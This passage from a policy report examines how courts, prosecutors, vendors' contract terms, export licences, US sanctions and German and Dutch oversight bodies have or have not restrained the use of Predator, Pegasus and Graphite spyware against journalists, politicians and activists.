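| April 2026, Konstantinos Tzavellas | The Athens court's referral: more suspects, possible espionage, illegal sales after December 2022 | The original inquiry already knew the evidence; nobody proved that attackers reached classified material |
| August 2026, Evangelos Bakelas | Four requests, from former prime minister Antonis Samaras, former minister Christos Spirtzis, and Koukakis and the victims' lawyer Zacharias Kesses | Nothing new; the people convicted cannot be witnesses |
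| November 2026, Bakelas | An espionage complaint by a serving employee of the intelligence service | Nothing new |

The referral came from the trial court, which, according to To Vima, asked prosecutors to consider whether four more people had taken part, whether espionage charges could stand and whether anyone had continued to trade in Predator illegally. Tzavellas replied that the witness who testified about illegal trading had been describing a big data analysis system. On espionage, he said nobody had shown that Spirtzis's phone contained classified emails when Predator targeted it in 2021.

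Spirtzis then tried to supply the missing fact. He submitted three emails, one marked confidential, and said they had been on his phone at the time of the attack and were still there. According to ot.gr's *Wiretapping Case File Shelved* (2026), Bakelas answered that investigators had already examined them. He may have been right that the emails were old evidence, but he dismissed them for that reason even though the previous prosecutor had rejected the claim because that fact was missing.

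Kesses also objects that Tzavellas should never have handled the file, because he had been the senior prosecutor overseeing the intelligence service while prosecutors were signing surveillance orders. Tzavellas was therefore deciding whether to investigate a service he had supervised, although this does not show that his conclusion was wrong.

### What Dilian told the Israeli court

The most important new material came from a lawsuit in Israel, where Dilian sued Koukakis for defamation in November 2025. The filing became public on 13 July 2026, according to Politis' *New Filing in Israel Reignites Greek Wiretapping Case*. Kesses said that in it Dilian admitted selling Predator to Greek state authorities, but insisted that the sale was legal and that he had no part in any illegal surveillance. The government's spokesman dismissed this as a lawyer's assertion.

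Bakelas read the filing differently. According to him, Dilian argued that a sale of Predator to a Greek agency, which Koukakis alleges, would have been lawful, but did not state that he or his companies had made one. A defendant's lawyer might well make this argument without admitting anything. Publishing the passage would show which reading is right.

It would not show whether Dilian was telling the truth. Bakelas also quoted him as telling the Athens court that Predator "has never entered the country", presumably through his lawyers, since he did not attend his trial. After his conviction, he told the Greek broadcaster MEGA that he had sold Predator to government agencies, according to To Vima. That statement would fit either version if he meant agencies in other countries. He filed the Israeli lawsuit three months before the verdict, so the conviction can't have been his reason for writing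 it, but he already had a motive to present his customer as a state.

A prosecutor would therefore have good reason not to rely on Dilian's word, but Bakelas ruled that he could not even hear it. He held that the four convicted people and five others involved in the case could not be witnesses, because a court would have to disregard testimony from people accused of the acts. Kesses called this "legal acrobatics".

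The rule is reasonable, since a suspect has a right to silence and a witness usually has a duty to answer, but it covers only testimony. A sale to a state would probably have left a contract, invoices, bank transfers and emails about delivery, and Kesses had asked prosecutors to seek documents from Israel. According to Koukakis's request, Intellexa executives whom the Greek authorities have never questioned could also be asked. Without the seller's testimony or the sales records, investigators are poorly placed to identify the buyer.

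Defenders of the archive decision can argue that officials cleared by an inquiry would never be free of an accusation if prosecutors reopened the case whenever someone repeated it, and that a misdemeanour court's suspicion is not evidence. But the official conclusion is open to the European Parliament's earlier objection that a private operation would not explain the choice of targets, who included a serving foreign minister, a former prime minister and the chief of the armed forces. The customer could have been a foreign state, and the trial prosecutor mentioned signs of Israeli involvement. A foreign customer would clear the Greek agencies but strengthen the case for an espionage inquiry.

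The same is true of the complaint that Bakelas rejected in November. The Press Project's *Υποκλοπές* (2026) reports that the complaint came from an intelligence employee who said Predator had infected his phone. Newpost's *Υποκλοπές* (2026) reports that he asked prosecutors to investigate espionage. If he is right about the infection, either the intelligence service was spying on one of its own employees or somebody else was.

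### What the Greek victims can still do

Bakelas wrote in August that his refusals applied "for the time being", so new evidence from the appeal could still reopen the file. The Press Project reports that prosecutors split the trial court's referral by seriousness, keeping espionage and the intelligence service's possible role at the Supreme Court and sending the rest to lower prosecutors. The trial prosecutor raised the testimony of a man whose prepaid card was linked to the spyware operation. That matter may lead to charges, but probably not against an official.

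Parliament has not helped either. The governing party's majority on the Committee on Institutions and Transparency refused to summon Dilian and Dimitriadis on the ground that neither is a public official, although Dimitriadis was one at the time in question.

Eight victims have sued Intellexa and 13 individuals for damages. A Reuters report in The Straits Times puts the claim at €1 million each, while *Predator* (Ντάφλος, 2026) gives a total of €7.6 million. The court will hear the case on 7 April 2027. Kesses says more lawsuits will follow. The victims may get money from the vendor's side, but the Greek state is not among the reported defendants.

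Koukakis has gone to the European Court of Human Rights instead. He complains that Greece failed to investigate his surveillance independently, impartially and effectively, according to Dnews' *Greek Predator Spyware Case Moves to European Human-Rights Court* (2026). This suits the evidence he has, because he does not need to prove who bought Predator, only that the authorities did not properly try to find out. The court can find a violation and award compensation, but it cannot convict anyone.

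### Polish officials and their successors

After Poland's government changed in December 2023, prosecutors began charging the people who had run the system. In October 2025 they indicted Michał Woś, a former deputy justice minister, over the purchase of Pegasus. Days later they charged a former deputy head of the Central Anti-Corruption Bureau (CBA) with unlawfully sharing material that Pegasus had collected. Notes from Poland reports that in February 2026 they also charged Piotr Pogonowski, who had led the Internal Security Agency, and Maciej Materka, who had led military counterintelligence. In Poland, prosecutors bring charges during an investigation, and an indictment then sends the case to court.

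Prosecutors accuse Pogonowski and Materka of letting their agencies use Pegasus although they knew it lacked accreditation, and of not checking whether it protected classified information. Both deny wrongdoing, and each could face up to three years in prison. Materka says it was his duty to give officers the best tools available.

These charges would apply even if every target had been a terrorist, so convictions would not establish that anyone used Pegasus against political opponents. The prosecutors' choice is understandable, because these charges are easier to prove. They require little more than the register of certificates and evidence that the head of the agency knew the system had no certificate. To prove political spying, prosecutors would have to show what an official believed about a target and perhaps open secret case files in court.

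Narrow charges also help to answer the complaint that this is prosecution by political rivals. The complaint has substance, because Donald Tusk's family was caught up in the surveillance and his justice minister also directs the prosecutors, as Zbigniew Ziobro did before him. Former officials of the Law and Justice party (PiS) could reasonably ask whether prosecutors would have investigated an unaccredited system as vigorously if Tusk's allies had bought it.

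Some of the evidence, however, is older than Tusk's government. State auditors found against the purchase in 2018, when PiS was in power. PiS can reply that the head of the audit office had once been a minister under Tusk, but the letters and invoices are dated 2017 and came from the agencies themselves. A judge can check them whatever the prosecutors' motives.

In practice, the alternative to prosecution by rivals was no prosecution. While PiS governed, any investigation of the purchase would have come under Ziobro, whose ministry had paid for it. Separating the posts of justice minister and Prosecutor General would deal with both problems and protect PiS as much as its opponents.

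Ziobro himself went abroad. Viktor Orbán's government in Hungary granted him asylum in January 2026, three months before it lost power. His supporters see him as fleeing political persecution, but his absence makes it hard for a court to test the accusation against the best-known official in the affair.

The Greek and Polish cases suggest that officials rarely face charges until their party loses power. New Democracy has governed Greece since 2019, before the Predator attacks, and the cabinet chooses the Supreme Court prosecutor. But two countries are a small sample, and Spain differs from both.

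### Spanish judges and the unanswered letters

Spain's prime minister and three of his ministers were victims of Pegasus, so the government had good reason to want the culprit found. Judge José Luis Calama of the National Court still had to shelve the case in July 2023 without identifying anyone. He reopened it when French investigators offered information about Pegasus attacks in France, but this did not identify anyone either, and he shelved the case again in January 2026 (The Diplomat in Spain, *The National Court dismisses the 'Pegasus case' for the second time*, 2026).

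Calama had repeatedly sent Israel letters rogatory, which are formal requests from one country's court for another's help, seeking records from NSO Group and testimony from its chief executive. Israel did not carry out the requests. Calama wrote that the case would stay dormant unless Israel responded, which he thought unlikely, or new evidence turned up elsewhere.

Israel may have had reasons other than protecting NSO. The records would presumably name the customer, and if that customer was a foreign government, releasing them could damage Israel's relations with it and warn other buyers that their purchases might become public. Those reasons would apply to almost any request for a spyware vendor's records. A vendor's home state can therefore stop a foreign criminal investigation by not answering its requests.

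Cases in Barcelona have another possible source of evidence, because the suspected customer is Spain's own intelligence service, the CNI. On 12 February 2026, an investigating court closed the case of three members of Òmnium Cultural, a pro-independence cultural association. Òmnium appealed, complaining that the judge had taken no investigative steps. The Barcelona High Court reopened the case, finding evidence of a crime and possible CNI involvement, according to Diari Catalunya's *Investigation into Pegasus espionage against Òmnium members reopened*. The High Court also asked Spain's cabinet to declassify whatever the CNI holds on the infections and sent another request to Israel.

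The request to Israel will probably go unanswered too. The Spanish cabinet can answer the other request, but it must also decide whether to expose its own intelligence service. If it refuses, it will at least be clear who in Madrid made the decision, and voters and judges can challenge that more easily than a decision made in Jerusalem.

Another Barcelona court agreed in September 2025 to investigate a complaint by five businesspeople and technology developers. Catalan News' *Court investigates Pegasus manufacturers and former Civil Guard and intelligence officials* (2025) lists the people summoned as suspects, including former CNI director Paz Esteban, two former heads of the Civil Guard police force, NSO's Shalev Hulio and Omri Lavie, and Isaac Zack of the company behind Candiru. The complaint is the first to ask a Spanish court to investigate Candiru, which the government has never admitted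 buying.

An investigation may not lead to charges, and the executives are unlikely to appear unless Israel cooperates. But a former intelligence chief came under investigation while the government she had served was still in power. This was possible because victims in Spain can take a complaint directly to an investigating judge. In Greece, the victims had to persuade the prosecutor who had already closed the case.

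### Suing the vendor in California

WhatsApp sued NSO Group in a federal court in California over attacks on 1,400 of its users in 2019. It could begin the case without help from Israel or any spyware customer because the attacks had gone through its own servers, which gave it records of them. NSO claimed the immunity of the governments it worked for, but the American courts refused to extend that immunity to a private company. NSO then had to defend the case, and its executives had to testify under oath. This made public the evidence that NSO ran the servers that installed Pegasus, while Calama was still waiting to question the company's chief executive.

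In 2025 a jury ordered NSO to pay WhatsApp about $444,000 in compensation for its costs and $167 million in punitive damages, meant to punish the company and deter others. Judge Phyllis Hamilton ruled the punitive damages excessive and cut them to about $4 million, nine times the compensation, leaving a total of about $4.4 million (Kovacs, 2025, *NSO Ordered to Stop Hacking WhatsApp, but Damages Cut to $4 Million*).

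NSO charged up to $6.8 million for a year's use of its WhatsApp method. The original award equaled the price of roughly 25 such licenses, while the reduced award is less than the price of one. A vendor could treat the reduced award as a cost of doing business. It comes to about $3,100 for each person attacked, and the money goes to WhatsApp, not to them.

Hamilton also issued an injunction, which could hurt NSO more. It forbids the company to attack people through WhatsApp, a way of hacking phones that its customers had paid for. In June 2026 WhatsApp asked her to hold NSO in contempt for violating the injunction. A security engineer at Meta, WhatsApp's parent company, testified that he had found 23 new accounts whose registration patterns, devices and connections matched earlier NSO testing.

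On 16 October Hamilton refused to hold NSO in contempt. Contempt requires "clear and convincing" evidence, a stricter standard than the usual civil test of more likely than not, and the engineer had not explained in detail how he had found the accounts. WhatsApp feared that a detailed explanation would show NSO and other vendors how to avoid detection. Hamilton wrote that WhatsApp had taken "a calculated risk" by holding back (Smalley, 2026, *Judge denies WhatsApp's bid to hold spyware maker in contempt*). Apple had dropped its own lawsuit against NSO in September 2024 for a similar reason.

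Natalia Krapiva of Access Now, a digital rights group, warned that demanding such disclosures would lead to "complete impunity for the spyware industry". That goes too far, since WhatsApp won the main case. But the problem will return whenever a company accuses a vendor of new attacks, because proving them would reveal how the company could detect the next ones. Still, if Hamilton had accepted the engineer's conclusion without his reasons, NSO could not have challenged it, and it might have been wrong. An expert appointed by the court could examine the method in confidence and report whether it supports the accusation. NSO's lawyers could question the expert without seeing the method, although they would object, with some justification, that they could not read the evidence against their client.

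People whose phones NSO's customers hacked have had a much harder time suing in California than WhatsApp did. Carlos Dada and colleagues at El Faro, a Salvadoran news outlet, sued NSO there in 2022 over Pegasus infections. A judge dismissed the case in 2024, reasoning that it did not belong in an American court. An appeals court revived it in July 2025, but it ended in another dismissal in September 2026. WhatsApp had its company and servers in California, while most of El Faro's journalists worked in El Salvador, where the government was the obvious suspect.

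## Did sellers' terms, export licences and sanctions restrain anyone?

A vendor can stop serving a customer, its home state can refuse to let it export, and a rich foreign government can refuse to do business with the vendor. None of these steps requires proof in court of who hacked a phone, or help from the government that did the spying. The Greek and Spanish investigations stalled because they lacked that proof and help. But vendors and foreign governments act for their own reasons, and the people under surveillance cannot make them act.

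### What vendors promise

NSO and Paragon both say that they vet their customers and can cut off any that break the terms. When the United States blacklisted NSO in November 2021, the company replied that its controls had already led to "multiple terminations" of contracts with agencies that misused its products, Arab News reported. NSO's yearly reports used to state how many customers it had rejected, investigated, suspended or cut off over human rights abuses. The latest report leaves out these figures, according to *Critics pan spyware maker NSO's transparency claims*, whose sources think NSO is trying to persuade Washington to lift the blacklisting.

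NSO says nobody at the company can see what customers collect. If so, it learns of misuse only when a customer admits it or someone else exposes it. If the Polish experts are right about its technical access, NSO could have noticed that a customer was reading an opposition campaign manager's messages. It may have preferred not to look, since few intelligence agencies would buy a product whose maker monitored what they collected.

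Citizen Lab found that a zero-click attack in 2026 had put Pegasus on the phone of Vladan Đokić, the rector of the University of Belgrade in Serbia, according to *Spyware found on devices belonging to prominent Serbian critics as elections loom* (Otto, 2026). Đokić had publicly backed the student protests against corruption, and the authorities had raided his offices in March. The SHARE Foundation, a Serbian digital rights group, said this was the second confirmed Pegasus infection in the country that year.

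The published findings do not name the customer, which could be a Serbian agency or a foreign one. NSO's terms limit Pegasus to use against crime and terrorism, but a government used it on a university rector five years after NSO first pointed to its terminations.

### Who ended Paragon's contracts with Italy?

Italy is a better test because both sides have described the break. Its domestic intelligence agency began using Graphite in 2023 and its foreign one on 23 January 2024, according to *Italian lawmakers say Italy used spyware to target phones of immigration activists*. L'Indipendente's *Attivisti sorvegliati e giornalisti spiati dallo Stato italiano* (2025) reports that the contract explicitly prohibited use against journalists and human rights activists.

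WhatsApp sent its warnings on 31 January 2025. Six days later, Kirchgaessner and Giuffrida (2025) reported in *Spyware company Paragon Solutions ends contract with Italy* that Paragon had ended its contract. According to Osservatorio Nessuno's *Italy's intelligence oversight committee COPASIR report on Graphite spyware raises more questions* (2025), the Italian government first played down the affair, then acknowledged that the contracts were still in force, and later said it had suspended them.

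There are three conflicting accounts of how Paragon's contract with the Italian agencies ended. Paragon said it left because the log check was refused, and intelligence officials replied that the two sides had parted by agreement. Copasir reported in June that the agencies had suspended Graphite on 14 February and then decided to end the contract themselves.

Paragon's account has a gap too. Calcalist's *Italy and Israeli spyware firm Paragon cut ties amid surveillance scandal* reports that the company says it cut ties when the first media reports appeared. Italy's refusal could have prompted that decision only if Paragon made its offer and Italy turned it down within about a week. Otherwise, Paragon left later than it says or for a different reason.

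The date of the last software update would help settle this. Sandvik (2026), in *About Paragon spyware, Oxygen Forensics, and speaking in London*, quotes Paragon as saying that its system becomes "ineffective in about 12 hours" without essential updates. If Paragon stopped sending them on 6 February, the agencies had no working system left to suspend on the 14th.

### Did the contract protect anyone?

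The contract's ban on targeting activists did not protect Luca Casarini and Beppe Caccia. The foreign agency began watching them in September 2024, with the approval of the government's intelligence coordinator, Alfredo Mantovano. Copasir judged this lawful because the agency suspected the two men of aiding illegal immigration, and a Sicilian court has since ordered them to stand trial on that accusation. An agency can always say that it is watching someone as a suspect and not as an activist, and sometimes this will be true. But when the contract leaves that decision to the customer, the ban adds little restraint beyond the customer's own judgement.

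When Paragon explained its departure in June, it complained about the possible hacking of the journalist Francesco Cancellato, which Italy denies. It did not mention the two activists Italy admits surveilling. Ten days later it referred more generally to "suspected misuse" beyond the contract's conditions, according to LaPresse (2025).

Still, Paragon was the first spyware maker to publicly acknowledge ending a government contract over abuse, according to The Record's *Spyware maker cuts ties with Italy after government refused audit*. But it acted only after WhatsApp had made the attacks public. Sandvik also quotes a Wired report that the company "has no technical way to know if customers misuse its software" and cannot cut off a customer that does. This fits its offer to Italy, since Paragon needed the agencies' consent to read their logs. Copasir refused the offer because it considered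 its own search of the Graphite databases equivalent, Citizen Lab reports.

If Paragon really cannot see what its customers do, it probably cannot say who hacked Cancellato. It told Copasir that the two intelligence agencies were its only Italian customers, according to Copasir's *Relazione sull'utilizzo dello spyware «Graphite»* (2025). Giorgia Meloni has hinted that another European customer was responsible. If she is right, Paragon punished the wrong customer, and the one that hacked the journalist may still have Graphite.

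A vendor can cut off a customer by withholding updates, though not instantly. Paragon's figure of 12 hours comes from the company, and nobody has tested it in public. Withholding updates works less well for some other products. Citizen Lab found that Russia had used a tool from Cellebrite, which extracts data from phones seized by police, on an activist's phone after the company cancelled the contract.

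Paragon also has a commercial reason not to find out too much. 404 Media's *We Sued ICE to Get Its Spyware Contract* describes contract papers in which the company offers to help customers by "minimizing the risk of exposure and attribution", and calls the secrecy rules built into the system "guardrails". These rules protect the customer, not the person whose phone is hacked. Terms of use, which AI companies also rely on, work only if somebody discovers a breach. Paragon's terms depend on WhatsApp and Citizen Lab to do so, yet the company sells its customers help in hiding from both.

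### Export licences

An Israeli vendor needs a licence from the defence ministry before it can sell spyware abroad. The ministry could have stopped NSO from selling Pegasus to Poland and Hungary, or Paragon from selling Graphite to Italy. But the ministry approves the buyer, not each person the buyer targets. All three countries belong to the European Union and NATO, so they would pass almost any test of whether a country is a suitable customer.

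An export licence could include conditions that apply after the sale. For example, it could require the customer to let an independent expert search the logs whenever there is credible evidence of a spyware attack on a journalist, and expire if the customer refused. Italy would then have had to choose between allowing the search and losing Graphite. But Israel would have to be willing to impose such a condition on friendly governments, and it has not carried out Spain's requests for NSO's records.

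The US Commerce Department added companies from the Intellexa group in Greece, Hungary, Ireland and North Macedonia to its Entity List, according to HSToday's *Commerce Department Adds Four Entities to Entity List*. If one country's authority scrutinises a vendor spread over several countries too closely, the vendor may be able to sell through a company in another.

In June 2026 the Greek opposition party PASOK demanded to know whether ministries had helped Intellexa export. It cited a newspaper report about letters of recommendation and certificates of good standing related to Predator (Simits, 2026, *Opposition demands answers over alleged state role in Predator scandal*). So far this is only an allegation. A certificate of good standing may confirm only that a company is properly registered, but a letter of recommendation from a ministry would be much more damaging, because it would mean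 that officials had vouched for the vendor while the government described Predator as a private affair.

### What the United States banned

The United States has used three kinds of restriction. The Commerce Department's Entity List cuts companies off from American technology. President Joe Biden's March 2023 executive order forbids federal agencies to use commercial spyware that poses significant risks to national security or that foreign governments are likely to misuse. Treasury sanctions freeze a person's American assets and forbid Americans to do business with them.

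| Measure | Aimed at | What has happened since |
|---|---|---|
| Entity List, 2021 | NSO, Candiru and two other firms | Officials said in May 2025 that NSO would stay on it; NSO wants to come off |
| Entity List, 2023 | Four Intellexa and Cytrox companies | Predator attacks continued into 2025 |
| Executive order, 2023 | Federal agencies that buy spyware | Officials said in May 2025 that they would keep it; the immigration agency restarted a Paragon contract that August |
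| Sanctions, 2024 | Intellexa's companies and people | Treasury removed three people in December 2025; Tal Dilian remained |

The blacklisting of NSO "significantly dented the company's financial fortunes", according to Stars and Stripes (2025). *After Pegasus Was Blacklisted, Its CEO Swore Off Spyware* (Gee, 2024) describes how NSO's former chief executive, Shalev Hulio, moved into artificial intelligence and security companies with old colleagues.

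It did not shrink the trade as a whole. A year later, Mazzetti, Bergman and Stevis-Gridneff reported in *How the Global Spyware Industry Spiraled Out of Control* that the market was booming and that the US Drug Enforcement Administration was itself secretly using spyware, Paragon's Graphite. Governments that wanted to avoid NSO's reputation could buy from Paragon, which presented itself as the ethical alternative, so some of the money probably moved from one vendor to another.

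Sanctions have not stopped Intellexa either. The Record's *Intellexa founder, three others sentenced to 8 years in prison* reported in February 2026 that researchers were still detecting its infrastructure around the world. Somebody targeted a Pakistani human rights lawyer with Intellexa's Predator spyware in the summer of 2025, more than a year after the first sanctions. Intellexa might have sold more without the sanctions, but nobody outside the company can measure that.

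On 30 December 2025 the Treasury took Sara Hamou, Merom Harpaz and Andrea Gambazzi off the sanctions list. Its announcement gave no reason, but the department told Reuters that the removal was part of the "normal administrative process", according to The Hacker News (2025). Eight weeks later the Athens court convicted Hamou. John Scott-Railton of Citizen Lab told The Record that banks would not want customers with such a conviction, so the Greek judgment may now have some of the same effect as the sanctions.

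### The immigration agency's contract

The clearest test of the executive order is a $2 million contract for Graphite that US Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) gave Paragon in September 2024, without inviting other bids. In October the government ordered work to stop while the White House reviewed the purchase. ICE reactivated the contract in August 2025, while the executive order was still in place. In the meantime, Paragon had left Italy over what it called suspected misuse.

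These dates appear in a letter of 23 July from Senator Gary Peters (2026), the senior Democrat on the Senate Homeland Security Committee, to ICE's acting director. Peters asked for the spyware reports that the executive order requires agencies to send to the president's national security adviser. Committee staff had first requested a briefing in December 2025 and had received no substantive answer. ICE may have had a good argument for restarting the contract, because an American private equity firm had bought Paragon in 2024, which might reduce the risk of foreign espionage. But without the reports, Congress cannot tell whether anybody made that argument or checked it.

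It is also unclear what ICE uses now. Todd Lyons, then its acting director, told members of Congress in a letter on 1 April 2026 that he had approved the purchase and use of spyware, citing foreign terrorist organisations that use encrypted apps. In May the Department of Homeland Security said that ICE had no relationship with Paragon or its parent company. A procurement notice shows that the contract closed on 20 January, according to Immigration Policy Tracking Project's *ICE to gain access to sophisticated foreign-made spyware*.

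Lyons may have been describing an approval that was no longer backed by a contract, or ICE may have another vendor. Julie Mao of Just Futures Law, which is suing for the records, asked in an email to Joffe-Block (2026) whose spyware ICE uses if not Paragon's. The contract papers that 404 Media obtained through its own lawsuit are almost entirely blacked out.

Lyons wrote that ICE would respect the constitution. Cooper Quintin of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, told CyberScoop (2026) that this left ICE free to decide that an administrative subpoena, which an agency issues itself without a judge, was enough. If ICE did so, the United States would require less prior approval for spyware than Poland did. There is no public evidence that it has, but Michigan Public (2026) reported that ICE has used other surveillance tools extensively on Americans who protested against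 it.

### American owners

The two best-known Israeli vendors, NSO and Paragon, now have American owners. A group of US investors bought NSO in 2025. Paragon's owner, AE Industrial Partners, merged it with REDLattice, an American company that plans to list on Nasdaq around the end of 2026. The two businesses had combined revenue of $267 million in the year to June, up 29 percent from the year before, according to Smalley (2026), in *Controversial spyware firm Paragon to go public by end of year*. Losing Italy as a customer evidently did the group no lasting harm, and ICE's whole contract was worth less than 1 percent of that revenue.

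American ownership could make the vendors easier to control. A listed company has to publish more about its business, though not whose phones its customers hack, and its shareholders can vote or sell. *Beware of spyware* (Khan and Oribhabor, 2026) reports that on the day REDLattice announced its plan, Access Now wrote to four pension funds about their investments in AE Industrial Partners. But Jen Roberts of the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, told Smalley that the listing also showed investors' confidence in spyware and was a bad sign for governments that want to limit its spread.

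### The Pall Mall Process

Britain and France started the Pall Mall Process in 2024 to get governments, companies and researchers to agree on rules for commercial hacking tools. It produced a code of practice in April 2025, under which states should control exports and use the tools lawfully and under oversight. The code is voluntary, and governments face no penalty for ignoring it. None of the restrictions described above came from the code, since the American measures are older and Paragon's break with Italy came two months before it. The code may be most useful as a text that national parliaments could turn into binding law.

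### Did foreign pressure do more than domestic law?

Ronald Deibert, who directs Citizen Lab, has called the blacklisting of NSO and the lawsuits against it a "roadmap" for reining in the industry, according to FIRE, an American free speech group. The timing supports him, because the United States acted against NSO four years before Polish prosecutors indicted Michał Woś over the purchase of Pegasus. The White House also stopped ICE's contract within weeks, whereas Poland's Central Anti-Corruption Bureau kept using Pegasus after auditors objected to the purchase in 2018.

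It is much harder to show that this pressure protected anyone in Europe. Poland stopped using Pegasus in 2022, the year after the blacklisting, but the Pegasus Project had also exposed the spyware's use around the world in 2021. Either event, or something else, could explain the decision. The American measures also had other aims, since the Commerce Department objected to foreign governments that pursued dissidents beyond their borders, and the 2023 order protects the United States. Neither would have stopped a Polish agency from misleading a Polish judge about spyware from a vendor that Washington had not listed.

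The pressure did not end entirely with Biden's presidency. Donald Trump's administration said it would keep NSO on the blacklist and the 2023 order in place, and it left Dilian under sanctions. But officials applied the rules differently. Biden's administration had stopped ICE's contract under the 2023 order, which did not prevent Trump's from restarting it, and the Treasury lifted sanctions on three people without explaining why.

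The injunction WhatsApp won against NSO is more durable because it binds the company whoever is president. Access Now wants Congress to write the 2023 order into law and explicitly ban domestic use of spyware. A statute would be harder for a new president to undo, and people an agency had hacked might be able to rely on it in court. Congress would still need to know which spyware agencies had bought, and ICE has not answered that question from a Senate committee with the authority to ask it.

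## Do stricter rules work?

None of the five European scandals took place in Germany, the Netherlands or Britain, where police forces or intelligence agencies also hack phones and computers, but under stricter rules than in Poland or Hungary. This suggests that strict rules prevent abuse, but the number of known abuses also depends on what share of abuses is discovered. A country with 20 abuses a year that discovers one in ten will have two scandals, and so will a country with two abuses that discovers both. Telling these countries apart takes evidence that does not depend on a target finding out, such as the requests reviewers refused and the breaches inspectors found.

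### Germany's right to a secure device

In 2008 Germany's Federal Constitutional Court established a basic right to the confidentiality and integrity of information technology systems. It covers the phones and computers people use as their own, if these hold enough data that access could reveal essential parts of their lives. Other rights already protected messages in transit and personal data in general, but this one protects the device itself. It applies as soon as somebody breaks in, because everything on the device is then at risk, whether or not anyone copies it. In *Verfassungsbeschwerde gegen die Regelungen der Strafprozessordnung zur Online-Durchsuchung und Quellen-Telekommunikationsüberwachung*, a summary of a complaint to the court, Gazeas (2018) ranks the secret search of a device as a graver intrusion than bugging a home.

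The Federal Constitutional Court has never read this right as a ban on hacking. Its *Judgment of the First Senate of 20 April 2016* (2016) accepted that the federal police may secretly search devices to avert international terrorism, as long as the law keeps the power proportionate.

In June 2025 Germany's Federal Constitutional Court (BVerfG) decided two cases on police hacking at the same time. One concerned the police law of North Rhine-Westphalia. The other, the BVerfG's *Teilweise Verfassungswidrigkeit der strafprozessualen Ermächtigungen zur Quellen-Telekommunikationsüberwachung und zur Online-Durchsuchung* (2025), concerned two powers in the code of criminal procedure. The first power lets the police break into a device to read messages that encryption would otherwise hide. The second, the online search, lets them collect anything on the device.

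The court held that only especially serious offences justify reading messages from inside a phone, and it graded offences by their maximum sentence. An offence with a maximum of more than five years is especially serious. One with a maximum of five years can be, depending on the harm and how the offender acted, and one with a maximum of three years or less never is. The court therefore struck down the power for offences in the last group. Police had held that power since August 2017, so for almost eight years the law let them hack phones over offences too minor to justify it.

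The online search survived, although it is the more intrusive power, because the law already limited it to especially serious crimes. The provision was still formally flawed, because a German law that restricts a basic right must name that right, and this one did not mention the secrecy of telecommunications. It stays in force until parliament replaces it.

The code also sets limits that the software must enforce. When the police hack a phone for its messages, the tool must be technically unable to collect anything except current communications and messages sent since the order. It may make only necessary changes to the phone, and must undo them automatically afterwards where possible. The police must log each use, recording the tool, the time, the device, the data collected and the unit responsible. Under these rules, an order to read Krzysztof Brejza's messages could not have yielded ten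 years of them, though an online search could have, because it has no such starting date.

### The reduced Pegasus

The standard version of Pegasus has far more functions than the German code permits for reading messages. The Federal Criminal Police Office (BKA) still bought Pegasus, in 2019 according to 9to5Mac's *German government privately admits buying Pegasus spyware* and in late 2020 according to The Wire's *German Government Admits Its Police Secretly Bought Pegasus Spyware*. Both articles rely on German press reports, which say that lawyers hesitated and that the BKA's version had certain functions blocked. The BKA began using it in March 2021 in selected terrorism and organised crime cases.

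If those reports are right, German law forced a change to the tool before anyone used it, which no Polish rule did. But the public has had to take the modification on trust. In *Einsatz von Produkten der Firma NSO Group Technologies durch deutsche Sicherheitsbehörden* (2021), a set of parliamentary questions, Renner, Korte and other left-wing members of the Bundestag recount that the government at first refused to answer, then admitted in a committee session that Pegasus had been used. They asked whether the federal IT security office had skipped the technical test it gave earlier tools, and what the BKA had told the judges who approved Pegasus.

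They also argued that there was no technical way to enforce NSO's contractual promise to keep the data from others unless German authorities ran the installation and all the servers themselves. In Poland, experts later found that NSO alone controlled the server that infected the phones. If Germany had the same arrangement, the log that the code requires would cover only the part of the system that the BKA could see.

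The Society for Civil Rights (GFF), a German litigation group, complained to the federal data protection commissioner in September 2021. GFF's *Data Protection Complaint* argues that storing intimate messages on NSO's servers would violate basic rights even if the company later deleted them. It also objects to Pegasus's use of secret security flaws, because a flaw that nobody reports to the phone's maker leaves every owner of that phone exposed. In June 2021 the Constitutional Court had ruled that authorities must weigh this risk against the benefit to investigations. Members of the Bundestag have since asked whether the government has a procedure for doing so, and whether it works when the flaws come from a private vendor. An agency that buys access may not know which flaw it is using.

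Germany's foreign intelligence service, the BND, is harder to assess than the police. In a court brief, the freedom-of-information group FragDenStaat (2023) cites press reports that the BND used Pegasus against people abroad without informing the parliamentary panel that oversees it. Germany publishes yearly figures on police hacking, but according to a question in the Bundestag, only a commission that meets in secret knows the details of the intelligence services' hacking. The absence of a German scandal is therefore better evidence about the police than about the BND.

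### A Dutch refusal every week

In the Netherlands, before an intelligence service may hack a device or use another of its special powers, the responsible minister must give permission and a committee called the TIB must then find that permission lawful. Two of the committee's three members have long judicial experience and the third is a technical expert. They check whether the measure is necessary and proportionate, whether a milder one would do, and whether it is as narrowly targeted as possible. The service cannot go ahead if the committee refuses.

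According to its annual report, the TIB reviewed 4,615 requests in 2025 and found 206 of them unlawful. That is 4.5 percent, up from 3.6 percent the year before. It rejected more than half of these at least partly because they were disproportionate. The services revised most of the rejected requests, for example by covering fewer people, and almost 70 percent then passed. That left 60, or about one a week, that the TIB still considered unlawful.

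Some rejections were only for careless paperwork, which the TIB partly blames on the civilian service cutting back its internal legal checks. Others concerned people or companies that the services did not suspect of anything but that might have information about a target. The TIB accepts such requests in some circumstances, but not on the scale the services want.

The TIB rejected one request from the military service to hack a system because it did not describe the technical risks. The TIB already knew those risks from its other work, but ruled that neither it nor the minister could judge proportionality without a description of them. In Poland, by contrast, the judge Igor Tuleya thinks he approved Pegasus without knowing it. Agencies would find it much harder to hide such information from a committee that includes an engineer and constantly reviews similar requests.

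The TIB also makes mistakes. In May 2025 the Council of State, the highest Dutch administrative court, overturned a rejection because the TIB had relied on incorrect facts. In another case, the TIB saw that it would have to reject the extension of an operation that had been running for years, so it suggested that the service apply again under a different law. It approved the new request immediately. The TIB says it wanted to avoid interrupting the operation during an appeal. Critics could reasonably ask whether a reviewer should advise an applicant on how to succeed, though the alternative was to stop an operation that met the requirements of the ordinary law.

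The CTIVD is the inspector that checks the services' conduct during and after operations. According to its *Jaarverslag 2025*, its staff have direct access to the services' computer systems, the services' employees must answer their questions, and it can question those employees under oath. The CTIVD can return to the systems whenever it has a new question.

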